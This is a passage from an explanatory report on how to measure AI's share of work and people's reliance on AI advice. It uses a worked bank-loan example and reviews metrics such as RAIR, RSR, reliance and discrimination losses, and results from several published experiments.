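The AI's share of lines can also rise without people writing any less. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day and then gets a model that adds 900 more, mostly for small tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. The AI's share goes from 0 to 90 per cent. If the same 1,000 lines had always been necessary, and typing them were the whole job, a 90 per cent share would make the engineer ten times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that the true gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

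Anthropic's numbers suggest that its engineers may still write as much code as they did in 2024, even though Claude now writes most of the total. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the new total, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times the entire 2024 output. This is a rough upper estimate, since it combines a typical engineer's output with a company-wide share and counts automatically generated lines as human. Claude's share would have to pass 87.5 per cent before the remainder fell below the 2024 level. A share of "over 80 per cent" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that engineers have mostly stopped contributing code, though someone who heard only that figure would probably think so. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates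 the gain in productivity.

Counting hours gives yet another figure for the AI's share of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, which makes the agents' share 86 per cent. Claude led 26 per cent of the R&D that month, although the hours cover the whole company. One person can run several agents at once, so agent hours can increase without anyone handing over more authority. Employees' hours may be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers allocate their time, which could show whether they spend it choosing directions, checking results or doing neither. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, so supervision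 at AL4 could be quite limited.

OpenAI has published a count that comes closer to recording human decisions. In September 2026 it said that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Each intervention involves a particular person, so an investigator can ask what that person changed. But the percentage alone doesn't distinguish restarting a crashed job from rejecting the agent's plan.

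Anthropic and OpenAI also define success differently. *When AI builds itself* counts a coding session as successful only if Claude clearly accomplished the user's tasks without needing corrections, which it did in 76 per cent of the most open-ended sessions in May 2026. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a person stepped in. A task that an agent finished after a correction could therefore count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic.

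### One change with three different shares

Suppose the bank wants its software to send applicants with two late payments to a loan officer instead of automatically refusing them. Amira, a product manager, specifies the change. A language model writes all 200 lines of code. Ben, an engineer, reads them and approves the release. The work has four parts: the design, the main code, the tests and the documentation. Amira directs the design and the main code step by step, but for the tests and the documentation she types a one-line request and looks over the result.

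| What the bank asks | Count | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | 200 of 200 lines | 100% |
| Who led the work? | 2 of 4 parts at AL4 | 50% |
| Who approved the change? | 0 of 1 approval | 0% |

All three figures are correct, and each can change independently. If Amira had requested the whole change in one sentence and left the design to the model, the leading share would have been 100 per cent for the same 200 lines. The approval share could also rise above zero. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they can merge, and the company estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

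Suppose the new code treats a payment as late if it arrived a day after a public holiday, and a customer complains about the delay to her loan. Amira never defined "late", the model supplied a definition, and Ben missed the problem, so all three contributed to the error. A release record can show that Ben approved this version, but whether he must justify it depends on the duties the bank gave him. If the bank's RACI chart names the head of lending as accountable for the rules on refusals, she must answer for the error even though she did not write, lead or approve any of the work. That would still be true if the AI's share were 100 per cent in every row.

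The shares can still help her prepare to face the customer or a regulator. If the model led a part of the work, the reasons for its choices may exist only in a transcript that no employee has read.

The same counts give odd results for the hundred loans. Suppose the model drafts a letter to each applicant announcing the decision it recommends, and the officer rewrites the letter only when rejecting that recommendation. The model writes 92 of the 100 letters, but 70 of those announce a decision that the officer had already reached alone. The officer approves all 100 letters. The leading share is probably either 0 or 100 per cent, because every loan goes through the same procedure. A rater would likely place the work below AL4 if the officer judges each application before seeing the advice, and at AL4 if the officer only supervises.

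## Counting when people follow right and wrong advice

Counting letters shows how much the model wrote, but not whether its advice changed the officer's mind. The judge-advisor protocol can show this because it records the officer's decision before and after the advice. If researchers also know the right answer, they can tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. Many recent experiments measure this with a pair of rates that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023).

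### Agreement, switches and the weight of advice

Some of the older measures can be calculated without knowing the right answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. For the hundred loans it is 92 per cent, including the 70 loans where the officer had already reached the same decision alone. The switch fraction, the share of decisions that a person changes after seeing the advice, is only 22 per cent.

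Weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical estimates. It divides the distance a person moved by the distance they would have had to move to adopt the advice completely:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 30 per cent and settles on 15 per cent, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. For a yes-or-no decision, the weight can only be 0 or 1. It is undefined when the advice matches the first judgment, because the denominator is zero. The officer and the model initially disagreed on 30 loans, and the average weight across those is 22/30, or 0.73.

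These figures would be the same if all 22 switches had been from a right judgment to a wrong one. Measuring over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) requires knowing the right answers. The officer rejected right advice in 4 of 80 loans, so the under-reliance rate is 5 per cent. The over-reliance rate could be 80 or 60 per cent, because researchers differ on which loans to count.

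### Eight ways a decision can go

The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how researchers label each combination under three views of reliance. The last column gives the number of loans in each.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Loans |
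|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 16 |
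| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

On the traditional view, every right final decision counts as appropriate reliance, whatever the first judgment was. The officer's rate is therefore the team's accuracy, 80 per cent.

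Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view. They exclude the four combinations in which the advice confirms the person's first judgment. If the person keeps that judgment, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they abandon it, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word. Two rates cover the remaining four combinations. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of those where they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their judgment, out of those where they were first right and the AI was wrong.

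RAIR = 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%

RSR = 4 / (4 + 6) = 40%

Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who follows all advice has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to save more decisions by resisting wrong advice than they spoil by rejecting right advice:

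RSR × (cases first right, advice wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, advice right)

This assumes that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them. The officer corrected 4 of the model's mistakes but overrode 4 of its correct recommendations, so the team was only as accurate as the model, one correct decision short of the standard. The officer therefore shows appropriate reliance in 80 per cent of the loans on the traditional view, but not at all on Schemmer's definition. Anyone comparing two papers that report "appropriate reliance" should check which definition each one uses.

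The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all eight combinations and classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Its labels are easy to misread because "over-reliance" here includes giving up one's own judgment for correct advice. The officer's 16 corrected mistakes therefore count as "beneficial over-reliance".

Cabitza's two metrics are odds ratios. Automation bias divides the odds of switching to wrong advice by the odds of resisting it. For the officer, this is (6/94) ÷ (4/96), or about 1.5. A value above 1 means that the AI's influence was harmful when its advice was wrong. Detrimental algorithmic aversion divides the odds of rejecting right advice by the odds of switching to it, which gives (4/96) ÷ (16/84), or about 0.2. A value below 1 is good. Casolin, Salim and Newell, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style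 on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), note that these ratios capture the same effects as Schemmer's rates. Automation bias is above 1 whenever RSR is below 50 per cent, and aversion is below 1 whenever RAIR is above 50 per cent. They used the rates because rates are easier to interpret.

### Which wrong advice counts

The officer's final decision matched the model's wrong advice on 16 of 20 loans, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent. Among the 10 loans that the officer first judged correctly, the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent, which is 100 per cent minus RSR. On the other 10, the officer and the model were both wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway.

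The smaller denominator keeps an officer's own mistakes from being counted as deference to the model. A new officer who ignored the model and got 18 of the same 20 loans wrong would have an over-reliance rate of 90 per cent on the traditional view, although the advice had no effect on him. His RSR would be 100 per cent, because he kept both of his right judgments.

For a bank that employs officers to catch the model's mistakes, however, 80 per cent is the more useful figure. Sixteen of the model's 20 mistakes got past the officer, and a wrongful refusal affects the customer in the same way whether or not the officer had already been about to refuse her. The 80 per cent therefore measures how well the officer performed the role of catching mistakes, while the 60 per cent is closer to the causal contribution of the advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) similarly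 argues that RAIR and RSR measure how a person used the AI, not whether the task still went well when the AI failed.

Under-reliance also depends on the denominator. It is 5 per cent of the 80 loans with right advice, but 20 per cent of the 20 loans where the officer's initial decision was wrong.

The exclusions work well only when there are two options. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applied RAIR and RSR to laypeople who had to choose between three diagnoses: common cold, influenza and dengue. If the patient has a cold, someone might first choose influenza and then switch to dengue because the AI suggests it. The AI's advice has then determined which wrong diagnosis the patient gets, but the case counts towards neither rate.

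### Fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure by asking 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them for an earlier project. Each participant classified 16 reviews, and after classifying each one, saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Half of the participants saw only the prediction, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text. The AI was normally right about 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

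The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a barely statistically significant increase. RSR stayed roughly the same, at 71.9 per cent without highlighting and 69.5 per cent with it. Neither group met the standard for appropriate reliance, because their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

Schemmer and colleagues infer from the RSR of 72 per cent that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, which seems too generous. An RSR of 71.9 per cent means that people without highlighting switched to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, but they switched to right advice only 29.6 per cent of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI predicted. People with highlighting switched to wrong advice 30.5 per cent of the time and to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time, so highlighting may have helped them tell good advice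 from bad, though not by much. The loan officer, who switched to right advice 80 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 60 per cent of the time, distinguished between the two better than either group despite having a far worse RSR.

The experiment also measured trust with a short questionnaire. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed both its right and its wrong advice more often.

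### When one rate rises and the other falls

Casolin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs. The AI was right about 7 of them. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second group also saw which pixels had influenced it, a third saw two photographs from the training data that the model had processed similarly, and a fourth saw those photographs with the influential pixels highlighted.

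| Shown with the AI's suggestion | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs, highlighted | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw similar photographs corrected more of their own mistakes than the group that saw only highlighted pixels. They also gave up more of their right answers than the group that saw no explanation. Final accuracy, in the last column, hardly varied, so it does not show these differences.

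In a second part of the experiment, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, people shown similar photographs guessed about 34 percentage points more accurately than people shown highlighted pixels. The photographs helped people predict the AI's suggestions, including wrong ones, but didn't help them reject the wrong ones. Casolin and colleagues suspect that well-matched examples make a wrong suggestion look convincing.

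Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found a comparable trade-off in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with the AI's advice on the screen from the start. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications. Showing the separate verdicts raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. These rates are not RAIR and RSR, because participants made no judgment before seeing the advice.

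The participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of their decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected right advice. The most accurate group, which saw the separate verdicts and a written explanation for each, was right 66.9 per cent of the time. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so these people would have done better by always following it. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, anything that made people more compliant tended to raise their accuracy, whether or not it improved their judgment. This is the basis of a criticism from decision theory that RAIR and RSR mix up how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

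### Novices, small rewards and simulated AI

Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, got 729 results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that had tested people and used behavioural measures. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Ten studies reported RAIR but only nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR without RSR, although the two measures are needed together.

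Studies that measured only agreement or switching did not qualify for the review, so it probably makes the field look more careful than it is. Only one of its two authors did the coding. Still, the general picture is clear enough:

| Feature of the study | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Participants were novices | 20 |
| People decided once before seeing the advice | 20 |
| Reported final accuracy | 16 |
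| Reported over-reliance | 13 |
| Reported under-reliance | 8 |
| The AI was simulated | 7 |

The studies had about 309 participants on average, which is plenty for many purposes, but almost none of the participants did the task for a living. In 45 per cent of the studies, the tasks weren't relevant to the participants' expertise. Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded car dealers because professionals might have found the task too easy. Experiments with novices can't show whether an experienced loan officer would be better at spotting wrong advice or so confident that she would reject right advice too.

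Recruiting ordinary internet users is defensible for some tasks. Schemmer and colleagues note that ordinary members of online communities often judge whether reviews are honest. The same defense would be harder to make for reading X-rays.

The rewards are also tiny. Participants earned an extra 12 cents for each right answer about a hotel review, and those Casolin and colleagues recruited through a crowdsourcing platform earned 5 cents for each bird. It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people follow wrong advice less often. Casolin and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and others in which people engaged more with explanations when good performance paid better. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer and had a lower median RSR, meaning that they gave in to wrong advice more often. The study describes this as a trend, so it is weak evidence,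 but it does mean that researchers can't correct a laboratory figure for low stakes by simply lowering the over-reliance rate.

Simulated AI is easier to defend because researchers write the advice and can decide exactly when it is wrong. They can get the same control over a real model by selecting its mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Either way, the AI in these experiments is wrong on half the hotel reviews, 5 of the 12 birds and a quarter of the cars, which is far more often than a bank would tolerate. People who see wrong advice every few minutes may become more suspicious than people who see it once a month.

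The experiments are still useful because random assignment lets researchers say that the photographs of similar birds caused the change in reliance, which they couldn't establish as clearly from real workplace logs. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to other settings than its size, so an RSR of 72 per cent for hotel reviews shouldn't serve as an estimate for loan officers.

### Deciding first changes the decision

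Schemmer and colleagues accept that making people decide before they see the advice, as their rates require, can change how people respond to it. Earlier research suggests that deciding first can reduce over-reliance, and RAIR may have been so low in the hotel experiment because people anchored to their first answers.

An RSR from such an experiment may therefore be too high for an ordinary bank, where the officer sees the recommendation on opening the file. An officer might keep 4 of 10 right judgments after writing them down, but never form most of the 10 if the advice came first.

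Schemmer and colleagues defend the measure as an approximation that at least shows whether the advice misled anyone. They also suggest that researchers could instead build a statistical model from decisions people make without AI, and use it to estimate what a person would have decided before seeing the advice. This leaves the task unchanged, but it would be a poor basis for holding a particular officer to account, because the first judgment in her file would be a guess about what officers like her usually think.

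Anchoring may distort comparisons between groups less than it distorts the rates themselves. In the bird experiment, all four groups decided first, so if anchoring lowered RAIR by a similar amount in each, the differences between them would still be informative. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiment made no first decision, but they still followed the AI more when shown more of its workings, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two experiments showed people different things, so the second result is suggestive but does not replicate the first.

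### Few cases and missing answers

The officer's RSR is based on only 10 of the 100 loans. Resisting one more piece of wrong advice would raise it from 40 to 50 per cent, but would change the agreement fraction by only one percentage point. If the loans are a sample of how the officer generally behaves, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent for RSR and from about 58 to 92 per cent for RAIR, which is based on 20 loans. A ranking of two officers by these figures would mostly reflect chance.

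A more accurate model leaves fewer cases that count towards RSR. If the model's advice were wrong in only 2 per cent of loans, and the officer's initial decision were right in half of those, the bank would need about 1,000 loans to find 10 that count.

Experiments can pool thousands of decisions, but participants who make more initial mistakes then contribute more cases to RAIR and count for more in the average. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculated both rates for each person and averaged the results. With 12 photographs, a typical participant would have had only about three cases for each rate. Individual scores varied widely, with an average RAIR of 41 per cent and a standard deviation of 37 points in the group without explanations.

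Some participants had no relevant cases, which gives a rate of 0/0. Casolin and colleagues set it to 50 per cent because they took this to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. In a group whose average RSR is 89 per cent, however, each participant given this value lowers the average. Excluding them would avoid this but would drop the people who agreed with the AI most.

A real bank would also lack the right answers for the 50 applicants the officer refused. It could still calculate the agreement and switch fractions for all 100 applications, but it could calculate the other rates only for the 50 it approved. Those rates would leave out every case where the officer followed wrong advice to refuse someone, which is the mistake a rejected applicant would want explained.

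Researchers sometimes have experts supply the missing answers. Mishra and colleagues had three automotive specialists decide which cars were overpriced, without showing them the AI's advice. A bank could ask a panel to review refused applications in the same way. The over-reliance rate would then measure how often the officer followed advice that the panel disagreed with. This is useful as long as readers don't treat the panel's opinion as fact.

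*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database. It counted an incident as over-reliance if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. This can show what share of reported incidents involve over-reliance, but not how often people over-rely, because the database leaves out the occasions when people followed an AI and nothing went wrong.

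### Longer work with language models

Nearly all of these experiments involve a single piece of advice that a person accepts or rejects, but a language model's output is often partly right. For example, a model might draft a ten-page credit memo with the right recommendation, a wrong income figure and a debatable paragraph about the housing market. If the officer corrects the income figure and signs the rest, the officer has followed some of the advice and rejected some of it, and the housing paragraph may have no right answer. Researchers could split the memo into separate claims and compute RAIR and RSR for the checkable ones, but they would need the officer's first judgment on every claim, and most officers won't have had one.

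People ask language models for help, but in most experiments participants receive advice without asking for it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports evidence that people are less susceptible to misleading advice when they have requested it. If so, experiments with unrequested advice may exaggerate how easily a chatbot misleads its users.

Over months of use, another problem, overdependence, may matter more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* separates over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, in which people habitually substitute the AI for their own thinking and may lose skills as a result. RSR can miss overdependence completely. Suppose that after two years of working with the model, the loan officer's first judgment is right in only 5 of the 20 loans with wrong advice, down from 10, and the officer sticks to it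 in 2 of those 5. RSR is still 40 per cent, but 18 of the model's 20 mistakes now get through, instead of 16, because the officer starts with fewer right judgments.

The traditional over-reliance rate would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, but it wouldn't show whether the officer had become more deferential or less skilled. Schemmer and colleagues suggest having people do a few tasks without the AI before and after working with it, to measure what they learn from it. The same test would show what they have forgotten.

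## Separating how often people rely on AI from how well they choose

A loan officer who often follows wrong advice from an AI model may be following too much of its advice overall, or may be following a reasonable amount but on the wrong loans. In the first case, the officer should learn how often the model is wrong. In the second, the officer needs a way to recognise the model's mistakes.

Common metrics tend to mix how often people rely on AI with how well they choose when to rely on it. A team's accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Looking only at wrong advice has a similar problem. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, misleading advice lowered non-experts' performance on an art task from 0.51 to 0.34, but lowered professionals' performance on a dermatology task only from 0.51 to 0.44.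 The professionals may simply have ignored more advice rather than judged it better, since they also switched to right advice just 10 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the non-experts. However, the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

### Why the same people seem to over-rely and under-rely

*A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This looks like under-reliance, since following more advice would have helped. But researchers who count the errors find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

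Guo and colleagues argue that the definition conflates judging how likely the AI is to be right with making the best decision given that judgment. Someone can do both perfectly and still follow wrong advice. If the model is right on 90 per cent of similar applications and the officer has no better evidence, following it is the correct choice, even on the one in ten where it turns out to be wrong.

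The usual definition also counts every wrong choice equally. Choosing the model's answer over the officer's is hardly a mistake when their chances of being right are 49 and 51 per cent, but it is a serious one when they are 5 and 95 per cent.

### Two losses on the hundred loans

The framework treats the final decision as a choice between two predictions, the person's and the AI's. Like RAIR and RSR, the framework's reliance level covers only cases where the two predictions differ:

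γ = Pr(final decision = AI's prediction | AI's prediction ≠ person's prediction)

The loan officer switched on 22 of 30 disagreements, so γ is 73 per cent. To judge whether that is too much, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who faces the same cases and calculate what this person could expect to score under different conditions:

R∅ = max over a of E[S(yᵃ, y)]

R = E[max over a of E[S(yᵃ, y) | v]]

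Here a is either "person" or "AI", yᵃ is that party's prediction, y is the right answer and S is the payoff. The signal v is everything the decision-maker can see, such as the application, both predictions and any explanation. For R∅, the decision-maker must follow the same party in every case. For R, the decision-maker can use the signal to choose which party to follow in each case. A third quantity, Rᵐ, is the best expected score for a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

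Suppose each right loan decision is worth one point, and the application files contain enough information to settle all 30 disagreements.

| Quantity | What the decision-maker does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R∅ | Always follows the model, which beats the officer alone | 80 |
| Rational benchmark, R | Switches on the 20 loans where the model is right and keeps the officer's judgment on the other 10 | 90 |
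| Constrained benchmark, Rᵐ | Must switch 22 times, so follows wrong advice twice | 88 |
| Actual performance, B | Switches 22 times, 6 of them to wrong advice | 80 |

The benchmark stops at 90 because the officer and the model were both wrong on the last 10 loans, and choosing between two wrong answers can't produce a right one. The gap between R and R∅, here 10 points, is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for the losses:

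reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R∅) = (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R∅) = (88 − 80) / 10 = 0.8

The officer over-relies by this definition, because a rational decision-maker would have switched in 20 disagreements and the officer switched in 22. But making the officer slightly more sceptical could save at most two loans. The other eight points depend on choosing better when to switch, which a reader would not guess from the earlier over-reliance rates of 60 and 80 per cent.

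The figure of 88 follows the paper's equation, which constrains only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix ranks all the cases, including those where they agree. Followed literally, it would let the rational decision-maker use the two surplus switches on loans where switching changes nothing. The result would then be 90, and the reliance loss would be zero. Guo and colleagues probably intended the equation, because it fits their stated definition of reliance. If their calculations followed the pseudocode, they would understate the loss from following too much advice.

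When comparing people, discrimination loss means little without the reliance level. Suppose a colleague makes the same first judgments but switches to the model's advice every time. She also scores 80, but her reliance loss is 1 and her discrimination loss is 0. That zero doesn't show that she can spot the model's mistakes, because someone who follows all advice has no choices left to make well or badly.

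### Three experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. They plotted the losses in charts and described their size mostly in words. The table's "above 1" and "below 1" entries follow from their ranking of the scores.

| Experiment | Task | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, 2019 | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Above 1 | Smaller when people saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap |
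| Bansal and colleagues, 2021 | Law school admission questions | Very small | Nearly all of a total loss just below 1 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, 2021 | Predicting rearrest | Lower when people predicted before seeing the AI's prediction | Slightly higher when people predicted first |

In the hotel experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that someone who followed its advice as rarely as they did would have scored below the AI alone, even with perfect judgment about when to follow it. The benchmark was only marginally above the baseline, so people had little to add. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether a team can beat both of its members. Both losses are divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline, so a small gap inflates them, and a loss of 1 here may represent a much smaller drop in accuracy than the same loss in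 another experiment.

Reliance loss was similar whether people were told the AI's accuracy or shown a heatmap of influential words, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suppose that the figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. This is a little puzzling, because the figure was the same for every review and couldn't by itself show which ones the AI got wrong.

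The law school questions give the clearest result. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, and the human-AI teams were more accurate than either alone. They found that explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and suspected that explanations made people over-rely. The re-analysis also found that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. People lost far more by choosing poorly which of the AI's answers to accept, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either loss. The pseudocode would also produce this kind of result if people over-relied, so the result is worth calculating independently.

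Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted rearrest before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. According to the re-analysis, deciding first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely. The evidence is shaky, because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a more cautious benchmark seems to describe the opposite effect on reliance.

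### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

The limits on a team's accuracy can be calculated from how accurate the AI is and how often people follow it, without knowing anyone's first judgment. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits for decisions with two options and calls the agreement fraction "adherence."

If adherence is higher than the AI's accuracy, the limits on the final accuracy are:

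lowest = AI accuracy + adherence − 100%

highest = 100% + AI accuracy − adherence

The officer followed 92 per cent of the advice from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, so the final accuracy had to lie between 72 and 88 per cent. It would have been 88 if all eight overrides had corrected a mistake and 72 if all eight had spoiled a right recommendation. Below the AI's accuracy, the highest value becomes 100% − AI accuracy + adherence instead. For the bank's model, this gives:

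| Advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy expected if overrides are random | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 92% | 72% | 75.2% | 88% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On a graph of accuracy against adherence, the possible results fill a tilted rectangle. Horizontal position shows how much advice a person follows, and height within the rectangle shows how well they choose. Schoeffer and colleagues measure this height as a quality score Q, from 0 at the bottom edge to 1 at the top. The officer's Q is (80 − 72) / (88 − 72), or 0.5.

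The ceiling of 88 matches Guo and colleagues' constrained benchmark because the officer never overrode the model when the two agreed. The two approaches differ at 80 per cent adherence, where Schoeffer and colleagues allow perfect accuracy. An ideal officer would override all 20 of the model's mistakes, including the 10 where the real officer's first judgment was also wrong. Guo and colleagues' decision-maker can't correct those 10 because it can choose only between the two predictions.

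The rectangle also shows that an officer who follows too little advice cannot outperform the model. If she overrides more than 40 per cent of this model's recommendations, she will do worse than the model alone, however well she chooses which ones to override. For a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the limit is 4 per cent.

Schoeffer and colleagues placed three earlier experiments in the rectangle. In one, by Liu and others, people with static explanations followed 85.9 per cent of the advice from an AI that was right about 67 per cent of the time. Overrides corrected the AI in 4.1 per cent of all decisions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 10 per cent. Choosing overrides at random would have given about the same accuracy. In another, an explanation that highlighted gendered features lowered adherence from 59.6 to 56.5 per cent, closer to the ideal of 57.1, but accuracy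 fell from 59.5 to 58 per cent. The third, by Tejeda and colleagues, found that people who classified images before seeing the AI's answer followed a more suitable amount of advice but chose less well when to follow it. Guo and colleagues reported the same pattern for the rearrest predictions, and the third experiment makes their result somewhat more believable.

Luck can make a team look better than its AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right 60 per cent of the time and people follow 95 of its 100 recommendations, random overrides have a 31 per cent chance of beating the AI. The loan officer's record is harder to explain by luck. Someone overriding eight loans at random would do at least as well about 5 per cent of the time, which is some evidence that the officer can tell good advice from bad.

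### Both faults in ten data sets

The distinction also appears in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they say they have detected it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the theory in *Beyond AI advice* to ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions. These included data from all three experiments that Guo and colleagues had analysed, but from Bansal and colleagues' experiment they used the review tasks instead of the law school questions.

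Their hit rate H is the same as RAIR, and their false alarm rate F is 100 per cent minus RSR. With z converting each rate into units of the standard normal distribution, the usual formulas are:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. The loan officer, with H at 80 per cent and F at 60 per cent, has a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.5.

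When the AI contradicted them, people in the ten data sets tended to keep their own answers. They adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and, given that the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, followed too little of it. Adding explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either measure.

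Which fault mattered more depended on the task. When judging hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent, so people could have gained a lot just by following more of its advice. A general warning about over-reliance would be bad advice for them. In a task about book reviews, people alone were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent, and people already accepted a reasonable amount of advice. They would have improved substantially only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

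### What the rational benchmark takes for granted

Someone has to choose the payoff function S. Suppose a default costs the bank nine times what a repaid loan earns. Approving an application then benefits the bank only if the chance of repayment is above 90 per cent, so an officer who refuses someone with an 85 per cent chance is acting sensibly from the bank's point of view, even though that person would probably have repaid. The applicant would weigh the decision differently. Any loss measured with the framework therefore depends on whose interests S reflects, and for accountability it matters whether those include the applicant's.

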